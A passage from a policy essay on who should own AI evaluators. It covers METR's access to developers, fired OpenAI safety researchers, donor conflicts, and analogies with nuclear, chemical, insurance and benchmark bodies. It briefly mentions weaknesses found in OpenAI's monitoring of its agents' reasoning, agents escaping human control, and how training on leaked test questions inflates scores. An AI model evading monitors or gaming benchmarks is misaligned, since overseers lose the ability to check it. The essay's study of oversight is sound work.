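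OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and can ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

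This reply is reasonable for a pilot, and six weeks may be enough to judge a set of alignment tests. But an employee can read colleagues' messages and talk to them without asking first, so the critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise of employee-level access.

Some critics think Anthropic's arrangement is weak too. SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also thought the staff was too small in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's internal documents, and noted that big banks get whole teams of examiners.

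Evaluators can fix a shortage of staff more easily than a lack of authority. A bank supervisor can order a bank to change its behaviour and can return without the bank's consent. METR has neither power over Anthropic, and hiring more researchers would not give it either one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An embedded evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

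Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to his post, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking its intellectual property. He denied doing so. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

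OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter covered and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI did not identify the information involved.

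Both sides could be describing the same conversations, since a company might consider a message to METR a leak while the employee who sent it considered it part of the investigation. Without more detail, an outsider cannot tell who is right about the motive. But if other employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, they will probably tell evaluators as little as possible to be safe.

Korbak's official role as METR's contact did not protect him. An approved list of contacts could help in principle, because the people on it would know they had permission to talk. Written rules on what staff may share, and a ban on punishing those who follow them, would probably do more. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking for protection from retaliation, among other conditions.

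Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI did not cut METR off. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test that had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and the November agreement followed.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR can survive without a developer's money, but it needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, which its $71 million would not buy. METR sometimes tests models without the company's help, as it did with those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, but only after their release.

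The need for access can influence people who have no interest in profit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a nonprofit expects to find four serious problems if it keeps its access to a developer for two more years. It thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the developer will end that access if it publishes a sharp criticism of a lesser fault. On average, publishing would leave 1.2 serious problems undiscovered. A researcher who cares only about public safety might therefore soften the criticism to keep the access. Hansmann's theory doesn't cover this pressure, because it doesn't come from profit, and a researcher who is more devoted to the mission may feel it more strongly.

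METR has described similar pressure. When it investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research, they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

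METR deserves credit for disclosing this, which few firms would do. Readers still can't tell how the report would have differed if METR had had a legal right to the transcripts. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access. These terms would make it easier to notice when a developer was withholding something, but the developer could still end the arrangement.

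### Donors who own shares in AI companies

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but its published rule does not mention investors in those companies. It receives grants on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led a $124 million investment in the company.

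Another big donor to AI safety work has a stake in Anthropic. Forbes reported that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. In November 2025, it estimated that the shares were worth $500 million. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the figures and includes Moskovitz's reply that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. The holding alone does not show that the shares pay for METR's work.

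A donor with no personal stake can still have a conflict of interest. If a foundation holds $500 million of a developer's shares and a damaging report lowers their value by 2 per cent, the foundation has $10 million less to give away. There is no public evidence that a donor has tried to change a METR finding, and a donor who tried would risk exposure by METR's staff. Having many donors also helps, because METR can more easily do without any one of them.

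The opposite bias is possible too. Several of METR's main funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Donors who already think AI is extremely dangerous may be more inclined to support work that produces alarming results than work that produces reassuring ones. A nonprofit could reduce both worries by publishing how much each large donor gives and asking donors to disclose their holdings in the companies it examines.

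### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR, and her staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. SE Gyges argues that many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

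People also move from evaluators to developers. In July 2025, when Korbak and Balesni published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with colleagues, Korbak worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo. Both later joined OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes for such a job, with its salary and shares, may hesitate to embarrass a future employer. But Korbak and Balesni seem to have kept an evaluator's outlook after they moved, and they say they lost their jobs because of it.

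Accounting has rules about people moving between auditors and the companies they audit. An American accounting firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. AI evaluators could adopt a similar waiting period, but it would make hiring harder. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that Barnes has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. Many of the people who know how to test an advanced model learned to do it at a developer.

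METR might be able to adopt a narrower rule that keeps recent Anthropic employees off its Anthropic team but lets them examine OpenAI. They would then be judging their former employer's main rival, and would first have to sell any Anthropic shares they still held.

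## What is a member-owned body good for?

METR can lose its access whenever a developer changes its mind. Developers might find it harder to shut out a body they controlled together, because each would have promised the others to let the inspectors in. American nuclear power companies have run such a body since 1979. But members can also tell their inspectors to go easy, so how strict the inspections are depends a lot on who the members are.

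### Hansmann's theory of ownership

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann, who had earlier explained why donors trust nonprofits, asks who should own organisations of every kind. He calls the people who deal with an organisation as customers, suppliers, workers or lenders its "patrons". The owners are nearly always one group of patrons, who control the organisation and keep what it earns after costs.

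Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, sums up the theory in a formula. Patrons who don't own the organisation face costs of contracting with it. They may be dealing with a monopoly, be unable to leave after investing in the relationship, or be unable to judge what they are buying. Owners avoid most of these problems, because they would only be cheating themselves. But owning has its own costs. Owners bear financial risk, have to supervise the managers, and have to agree with one another. The best owner is the group *j* with the lowest value of

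Oⱼ + C₁ⱼ + C₂ⱼ + … + Cₙⱼ

where Oⱼ is the cost of owning when group *j* owns the organisation, and Cᵢⱼ is what it then costs group *i* to contract with it.

Take an invented laboratory that tests AI models. The costs are in millions of pounds a year.

| Owner | Cost of owning | Developers' contracting cost | Buyers' contracting cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Buyers | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
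| Investors | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

Developers are few and know the business, so they can run the laboratory cheaply, but buyers would not trust its results. Buyers are the best owners here, but if quarrels among them doubled their cost of owning to 8, their total cost would rise to 11 and investors would be the better choice.

Hansmann thinks that the difficulty of reaching agreement among owners matters a great deal. Two or three owners can negotiate, but larger groups nearly always have members with very similar interests. For example, farmers' marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, even though handling several would spread the risk.

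Co-owners also find it hard to punish each other. Many American hardware shops jointly own the chain whose name they use, but fast-food outlets rarely do. Hansmann suggests this is probably because a fast-food chain must be ready to expel an outlet whose bad service harms the others, and co-owners who treat each other as equals seldom expel one another. A body that audits its own members has the same difficulty punishing them.

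The formula counts only costs to patrons, so it leaves out other people harmed by AI. Someone killed in an attack planned with a model's help may never have dealt with the laboratory. The owner with the lowest costs for patrons could therefore be a poor one for the public. Hansmann's points about control also apply to member-owned bodies that are legally nonprofits.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

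In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission found that obeying regulations was not enough and told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to the GAO (1991), Congress's audit office. The power companies had a shared reason to do so, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. Bill Lee, who ran Duke Power, said "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us", according to NEI (1999), the industry's trade association.

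The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how it worked by then. Its 27 members elected a board of 14 senior power company executives and paid most of its $81.6 million budget through dues based on how many plants and reactors each member had. INPO had about 360 staff, and roughly a third of the technical staff were on loan from the industry, usually for 18 to 24 months. Member companies also lent it more than 600 people for short visits in 2006.

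Teams that include these visitors inspect each plant. Oil & Gas Journal reports that an inspection takes five to six weeks and that INPO visits every site every two years. The inspectors use standards that the industry helps write and that often go beyond what the law requires. The company receives a written report and an overall numerical rating.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its plant ratings confidential, and members may not pass them on. Secrecy probably makes plant staff more candid, but it also prevents people who live near a plant from finding out its rating. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can see more. INPO encourages plants to show the NRC their results, and INPO must make sure that someone reports any defect the law requires a plant to report.

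If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take it up with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member, but suspension would have made it harder for the company to get insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the power companies also own, reads INPO's reports to decide whether it can insure a plant.

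The companies also share the cost of a disaster. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator must contribute to compensation after a major accident at any plant, as Reddy explains in a newsletter on AI insurance. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. Each power company therefore has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others train their reactor staff.

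Running a plant better also saves its owner money. Even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, an INPO executive told Camacho (2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63 per cent of its maximum output. By 2007 most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and median output was above 91 per cent. Workers' radiation doses and accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

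These are INPO's own figures, and we can't tell from them how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also became stricter after Three Mile Island and there were no non-members to compare. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry and blamed it partly on the plant's attitude to safety.

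Still, the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The two bodies work closely together and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

INPO may have trouble repeating its success with newer companies. Only one of nine firms in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers by April 2026, although others said they might. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's approach. The NRC also planned to inspect existing plants less, partly because it thought the industry's safety culture was strong. That reasoning is risky if companies cooperate with INPO partly because they fear the NRC.

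### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a similar problem with its reputation. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada.

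King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe the six codes of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which contained more than 100 practices. The codes told companies, for example, to keep reducing waste, but not by how much. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and no outside check was required. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the industry association had never expelled a member for falling short.

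To find out whether the programme worked, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals and estimated how much pollution to expect each year from a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They scored each factory by how its emissions compared with that estimate. They then averaged the scores for each company, giving larger factories more weight, and compared members with non-members.

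Companies that polluted more than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test could only detect an effect from companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had done harm, and more confident that it had not helped its members improve faster.

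The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before. Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

A later paper, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar non-member plants. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two thirds. Members may have taken accidents more seriously because an explosion embarrasses the whole industry in a way that routine emissions do not.

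The industry tightened the programme after King and Lenox published their results. It told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that it had introduced a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had partly credited his research with Lenox for improving the programme.

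In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling took a more favourable view of Responsible Care, citing analysis that credited the programme's success to pressure from executives at leading firms. The study of accidents fits that view better than the studies of pollution do.

INPO and early Responsible Care both relied on peer pressure, but only INPO's members inspected one another. Companies cannot press a rival to fix a problem that nobody has found. INPO could also turn to the regulator, the NRC. King and Lenox mention two occasions when INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and the NRC shut down one of the plants. INPO also had far fewer members, and they hardly competed because most were regulated monopolies. Because these differences occurred together, comparing two industries cannot show which mattered most. But outside inspection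 and a strong regulator are the easiest of them to create by law.

### The Frontier Model Forum

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) uses the examples of nuclear power and aviation to argue that industry bodies can play a useful part in governing advanced AI. The obvious candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. By Hansmann's theory, a few large companies in the same business should be able to run a common body fairly easily.

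The Forum publishes reports on how developers test and secure their models. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other through the Forum about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their systems. It has also helped pay for outside research through its AI Safety Fund. Koivula and Tlaie would like it to help start a larger fund for independent assessments.

But it does not inspect its members, rate them or publish judgements on their safety. Responsible Care went further here, because it required chemical companies to grade themselves against common codes. No member-owned auditor of frontier AI seems to exist. The outside evaluators working with OpenAI and Anthropic are independent nonprofits or companies. MLCommons, whose members include developers, chipmakers and universities, produces shared benchmarks but does not audit developers.

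Developers could copy parts of INPO. OpenAI and Anthropic have already assessed each other's systems, so visits by rivals' specialists are possible. The Forum could start with security or the monitoring of AI agents, where every developer has similar problems and an inspector could do the job without learning how to build a better model.

The nuclear companies had stronger reasons to cooperate than AI developers do. They did not fear that a visiting engineer would take their customers, whereas AI developers worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. AI developers, unlike nuclear companies, don't have to pay for each other's disasters. A nuclear plant that runs well also sells more electricity, while a developer that searches harder for dangerous abilities may only delay its own product. The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. The EU AI Office has legal powers over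 developers that sell in Europe, but far less inspection capacity than the NRC.

INPO also stays out of campaigns to promote nuclear power, because it thinks they would damage its credibility. The oil industry relied on a trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, which promoted the industry as well as writing safety standards for offshore drilling. The institute spent years opposing a rule that would have required every company to have a full safety management system. The government brought in the rule only after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in 2010. The commission on the disaster recommended a new safety body separate from the institute, but in 2011 the institute set up a safety centre within its own organisation.

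### Antitrust limits

American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Developers can usually share safety methods and write common standards, but they take more legal risk if they punish each other or exclude a newcomer.

In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed a case brought by Radiant Burners, which made gas heaters, to go ahead. The American Gas Association had refused to give the company's product a seal of approval, and gas companies would not supply gas for heaters without the seal. Radiant said that the association's tests were not objective and that Radiant's competitors influenced the decisions.

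King and Lenox note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties an industry can impose on itself. If the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to hold back any model that failed a common test, a customer could argue that the biggest suppliers had conspired to restrict supply. If the Forum refused to approve a start-up's model and cloud companies then refused to host it, the start-up could make much the same complaint as Radiant. According to Oil & Gas Journal, regulated power companies have less to fear from antitrust rules than oil companies do.

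Antitrust uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the US competition authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A body owned by AI developers could reduce its legal risk by letting independent staff judge the results, publishing its criteria and allowing appeals. It could also leave punishment to a regulator, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations did when it reported plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress could exempt joint safety work from antitrust law, but the exemption would need to be narrow, because an agreement between competitors to slow down for safety can also keep prices high.

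### Buyers and users

The hospitals, banks and government departments that buy AI resemble some of the farmers Hansmann describes. In the early twentieth century, farmers could not tell what was in a bag of fertiliser or hybrid seed, and investor-owned producers took advantage of them. Farmers formed cooperatives to supply these products. Investor-owned companies won back the market once quality was easier to check, partly because of federal disclosure rules. Buyers of AI evaluations may likewise need their own organisation mostly while they cannot easily tell good work from bad.

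Large buyers can share the cost of checking suppliers. Oil companies that hire tankers have shared inspection reports through a joint programme since 1993, so the owner of a badly maintained ship may have trouble finding work anywhere. In 2017 four large financial companies, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, founded TruSight to examine suppliers for all of them. S&P Global bought TruSight in 2023, which ended its member ownership.

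A group of banks could test an AI model once, through a body they own, to see whether it leaks customers' data or gives unlawful reasons for refusing loans. The members would want an honest answer, and together they buy enough to insist on access to the model. They would have much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons, because most of the victims would not be their customers.

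Ordinary chatbot users are too numerous and scattered to run an auditor. Hansmann's solution for such groups is a nonprofit without owners, but it would have the same funding and access problems as METR.

### Insurers and boiler owners

Insurers want to know about dangers because they pay for the damage. Three associations of American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It mainly supported other people's safety work at first, then became a research organisation a decade later. It now crash-tests cars and publishes their ratings. Insurers fund this work. The institute buys most of the cars from dealers, so that carmakers cannot send it specially strengthened ones.

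The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can add a harder test when cars start to pass the existing ones too easily. In 2012 it added a test that crashes only a front corner of the car into a barrier, and only three of the first 11 models did reasonably well. Carmakers then redesigned many cars, although no law required them to pass. Two of the institute's researchers, Teoh and Lund (2011), had earlier compared its side-crash ratings with real accidents. They found that in crashes on the driver's side, drivers of cars rated good were 70 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor.

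A sister organisation collects claims data from insurers showing the kinds of damage and injury each car model leads to, so the institute can check whether its tests predict what happens on the road. Evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities have very little evidence of this kind.

Insurers also helped to start Underwriters Laboratories (UL). William Merrill, an electrical engineer, went to Chicago to inspect wiring at the 1893 World's Fair for insurers worried about fires. He opened a laboratory the next year with insurers' money. Over the following decades, it came to rely on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. Its testing business became a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024, though a nonprofit kept control. Manufacturers still want the UL mark because shops, builders and local inspectors look for it. The example suggests that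 an auditor can stop relying on its founders' money, but that it then depends on the companies it examines.

In Germany, the owners of steam boilers organised their own inspections. Koivula and Tlaie describe a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 that killed one person. A qualified inspector could have found the fault. More than 20 businessmen then formed an association to inspect and insure boilers, and the TÜV organisations grew out of it. Boiler owners in other regions formed similar associations, and German states came to accept their inspections in place of the government's own.

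These owners had good reason to want strict inspections, because an explosion could destroy their factory and kill the people in it. The TÜV organisations later became international businesses that certify other companies' products for a fee. TÜV Rheinland was doing this kind of work when it approved PIP's quality controls, so the inspections no longer served to protect its own members.

Even boiler inspection did not require member ownership. In 1866 investors in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Like the German associations, it had to pay if it missed a crack. Whether an inspector has to pay for its mistakes may matter more than who owns it.

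### Could AI insurers do the same?

AI insurers do not yet have the kind of loss data that car insurers have. Car insurers handle millions of claims a year, so they can see quite quickly whether a new brake reduces accidents. AI insurers have no such record for AI-assisted biological attacks or for agents that escape human control, and it would be a disaster if enough of these events happened for insurers to set prices.

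The losses could also arrive all at once, because thousands of companies may use the same AI model. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI risks from their policies. An insurer that doesn't cover a risk has no reason to pay for tests of it. Koivula and Tlaie also think insurers find it hard to reward careful developers because the risks are global. They want clearer liability laws, so that developers have to pay for more of the harm.

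Insurers have little power over the largest developers in any case. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. If the premium were $30 million a year and a good audit cut it by a fifth, OpenAI would save $6 million, which is less than an hour and a half of its revenue at the August 2026 rate. AI developers also generally do not need insurance to release a model, whereas the law requires nuclear operators to have it.

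Insurers are more likely to influence companies that use AI for ordinary work. A chatbot that promises customers the wrong refund could produce many small claims, which are easier to price. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched publicly in 2025, combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. It is owned by investors rather than members, so it resembles Hartford Steam Boiler more than the car insurers' institute. If such firms receive enough claims, they might find it worthwhile to pool their data.

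### Associations of auditors

Auditors can also form a members' body, usually to set rules for their profession. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023) reported the launch of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Its founders, who included the heads of auditing firms, planned a code of conduct, training and eventually certification. They wanted auditors to answer to the public or a regulator and to have no financial ties to the companies they examine. Avoiding financial ties is hard if those companies pay for the audits.

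The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and others launched in late 2025, is closer to frontier AI. Its first standard sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. If one evaluator refuses to give up its right to publish, a developer can look for another that will. Such a standard could prevent this if it led all evaluators to refuse.

Auditors who form an association face antitrust limits too. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. An evaluators' association could probably require members to disclose who paid them, but setting their fees would be riskier.

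Members also tend to be lenient with each other, as Hansmann's theory would predict. Before 2002 the big American accounting firms reviewed one another's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy. A professional association is well suited to working out what competent practice looks like, but not to deciding whether a leading member should lose its right to practise.

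### The Coalition for Health AI

If each group has its own bias, it seems sensible to put several in charge together. The Coalition for Health AI, which began in 2021, tried this in American medicine. Its members include hospitals, universities, start-ups, patient groups and technology companies such as Microsoft and Google.

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), by Shah, Halamka and colleagues, proposed a network of laboratories that would test medical AI on data from different hospitals and patients. A program that detects blood poisoning well in a wealthy teaching hospital might miss cases in a rural clinic, and few clinics could discover this themselves. Leaders of the coalition and two federal officials co-wrote the paper, and the coalition planned to certify the laboratories rather than run them all.

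Critics pointed out that the likely hosts were large hospital systems and companies that also developed AI. A start-up might have to hand its product to a competitor for testing, and the competitor could learn from it or give it a poor rating. In 2024 several Republican members of Congress warned of conflicts of interest and feared that large companies would shape the rules for smaller ones.

The coalition's chief executive, Brian Anderson, replied that start-ups and patient groups also had a say. The coalition's draft certification rules, published in October 2024, required laboratories to disclose conflicts of interest and protect developers' secrets. Disclosure would help a hospital decide how far to trust a result, but it would be less help to a start-up that had no other laboratory to choose. A ban on laboratories testing their competitors' products would therefore have been better.

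By 2025 the coalition's best-known products were guidance for hospitals and a standard "model card", on which a developer describes how its AI was built and tested. The network of laboratories had made much less progress. Hansmann's theory would roughly predict this, because members with different interests can agree on a form more easily than on who should judge whose product. But the Trump administration's health officials also distanced themselves from the coalition in 2025, so it is hard to tell how much its mixed membership contributed to its difficulties.

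One group can also take control of a body that lets anyone join. The National Fire Protection Association, which writes the electrical code that most American states use, let all its members vote at its annual meeting. In 1980 it was due to decide whether to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited about 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable under antitrust law. Giving each group a fixed share of the votes would have made this harder, though a body split evenly between developers and buyers might then have trouble reaching decisions.

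## Who should own the shared tests, tools and test sites?

The steel companies packed a meeting because most American states relied on the same electrical code. AI evaluators also rely on a few shared programs, question sets and websites, and whoever controls one of these can affect many evaluations. Testing software can serve hundreds of evaluators for years, while an audit covers one company and goes out of date when that company changes its model, so the best owner for the software may not be the best auditor.

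### Why markets supply too few shared tests

Software costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a program for running tests costs £2 million to write and would save each of ten evaluators £400,000. Together they would save £4 million, so the program is worth writing, but no single evaluator would spend £2 million to save £400,000. A company could write it and sell copies for £250,000 each. A university group that would save only £50,000 would then go without, although an extra copy would cost almost nothing. Economists use the term "public good" for something that everyone can use at once and that is hard to keep from people who don't pay. Governments and charities often pay for such goods and give them away.

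A held-out test can't be made freely available, because it loses value as its questions leak. Suppose a model would get 30 per cent of 300 secret questions right, but its developer trains it on the answers to 100 of them. The model then gets those 100 right and 60 of the other 200, so it scores 53 per cent. Even an honest evaluator can leak questions by using them, because if the model runs on the developer's servers, every question is sent there. Someone therefore has to restrict access to the test and pay for new questions.

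Computing power and secure test sites are expensive, and only a few evaluators can use them at a time. An evaluator that needs a secure site for six weeks a year would waste most of the money it spent on building one. Sharing makes sense, but a country may need only one or two sites, so their owner could overcharge or favour some evaluators over others.

### Inspect: free software from a government

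Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the code. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, decides how the model will attempt them (with web browsing, for example) and chooses a scoring method. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model does. The tasks are separate from the software, so an evaluator can use Inspect and still keep its tests secret.

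The institute benefits from giving Inspect away, since other groups find faults in the code and write tests that the institute can run. METR had its own testing platform, Vivaria, but later moved to Inspect. This suggests that Inspect is good, since specialists rarely give up a tool they built themselves for a poor one.

Companies and nonprofits, as well as governments, publish free testing software. OpenAI released a program for running evaluations in 2023, and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI maintains a widely used one. But developers keep changing how their models connect to other software, so testing tools need constant repairs. A company may stop repairing its tool once it no longer needs it.

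Ministers could also lose interest in Inspect and stop work on it as abruptly as the White House stopped CAISI's reports, but they could not take back the copies people already have. Another group with the money and programmers could continue from the existing code.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit wholly owned by a government agency, develops testing frameworks and code with outside contributors, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. This arrangement may make it easier for companies to take part, but the government still has the final say.

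### AILuminate: a test governed by members

MLCommons, an association of developers, chipmakers, universities and others, launched a safety test called AILuminate in December 2024. It measures how well a chatbot resists prompts meant to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, such as violent crime. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate* that people from several fields helped develop the test through an open process.

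The test has more than 24,000 prompts. MLCommons published 1,200 of them as a demonstration and reported results for 13 systems. It also has a larger set of practice prompts and keeps other prompts hidden so that developers can't tailor a model to them, as its *Robust Assessment Standard* explains. AIwire (2024) reports that no model in the first round had been exposed to the prompts beforehand.

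A group of AI models judges the answers. The grade depends on how many bad answers a chatbot gives compared with several fairly small, freely available models. A good grade therefore shows that the chatbot did well relative to those models, but not that it reached a fixed level of safety.

MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations. Companies pay dues to join, and MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* also invites sponsors and volunteers. Employees of Meta and Nvidia helped present AILuminate at its launch. Companies like these know how models fail, and they may be more willing to accept a bad grade from a test they helped write. But they also have a say in what counts as a bad answer. MLCommons needs to keep the hidden prompts from people who build models, because prompts seen by a company's employees are no longer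 hidden from the company.

Developers can agree fairly easily that a chatbot should not help with violent crime, but they would probably find it harder to agree on a test that could delay a member's next model.

### FrontierMath: a test that a developer paid for

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them secret. A month later OpenAI said its new model, o3, had solved just over 25 per cent of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had paid for the test, but the public learned this only after the o3 announcement.

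Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark and owned them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to publicly name OpenAI, which it got shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch was allowed to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many never learned this. Most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to a post that The Decoder reported.

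Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to a planned set of 50. In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch mentioned a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

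There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can gain from seeing a test even if it never trains on it, for example by looking for training material on the same branches of mathematics or picking whichever version of a model scores best. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the 50 reserved problems would not be secret either, because OpenAI would own the questions. A specialist needs several hours to solve a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest. Even at three days each, ten specialists could solve all 50 in three working weeks.

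Epoch's freedom to run its own tests was useful because it gave the public a second result to compare with OpenAI's. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. This does not show that OpenAI's higher score was false, because OpenAI might have used more computing power and the two sets of problems were different.

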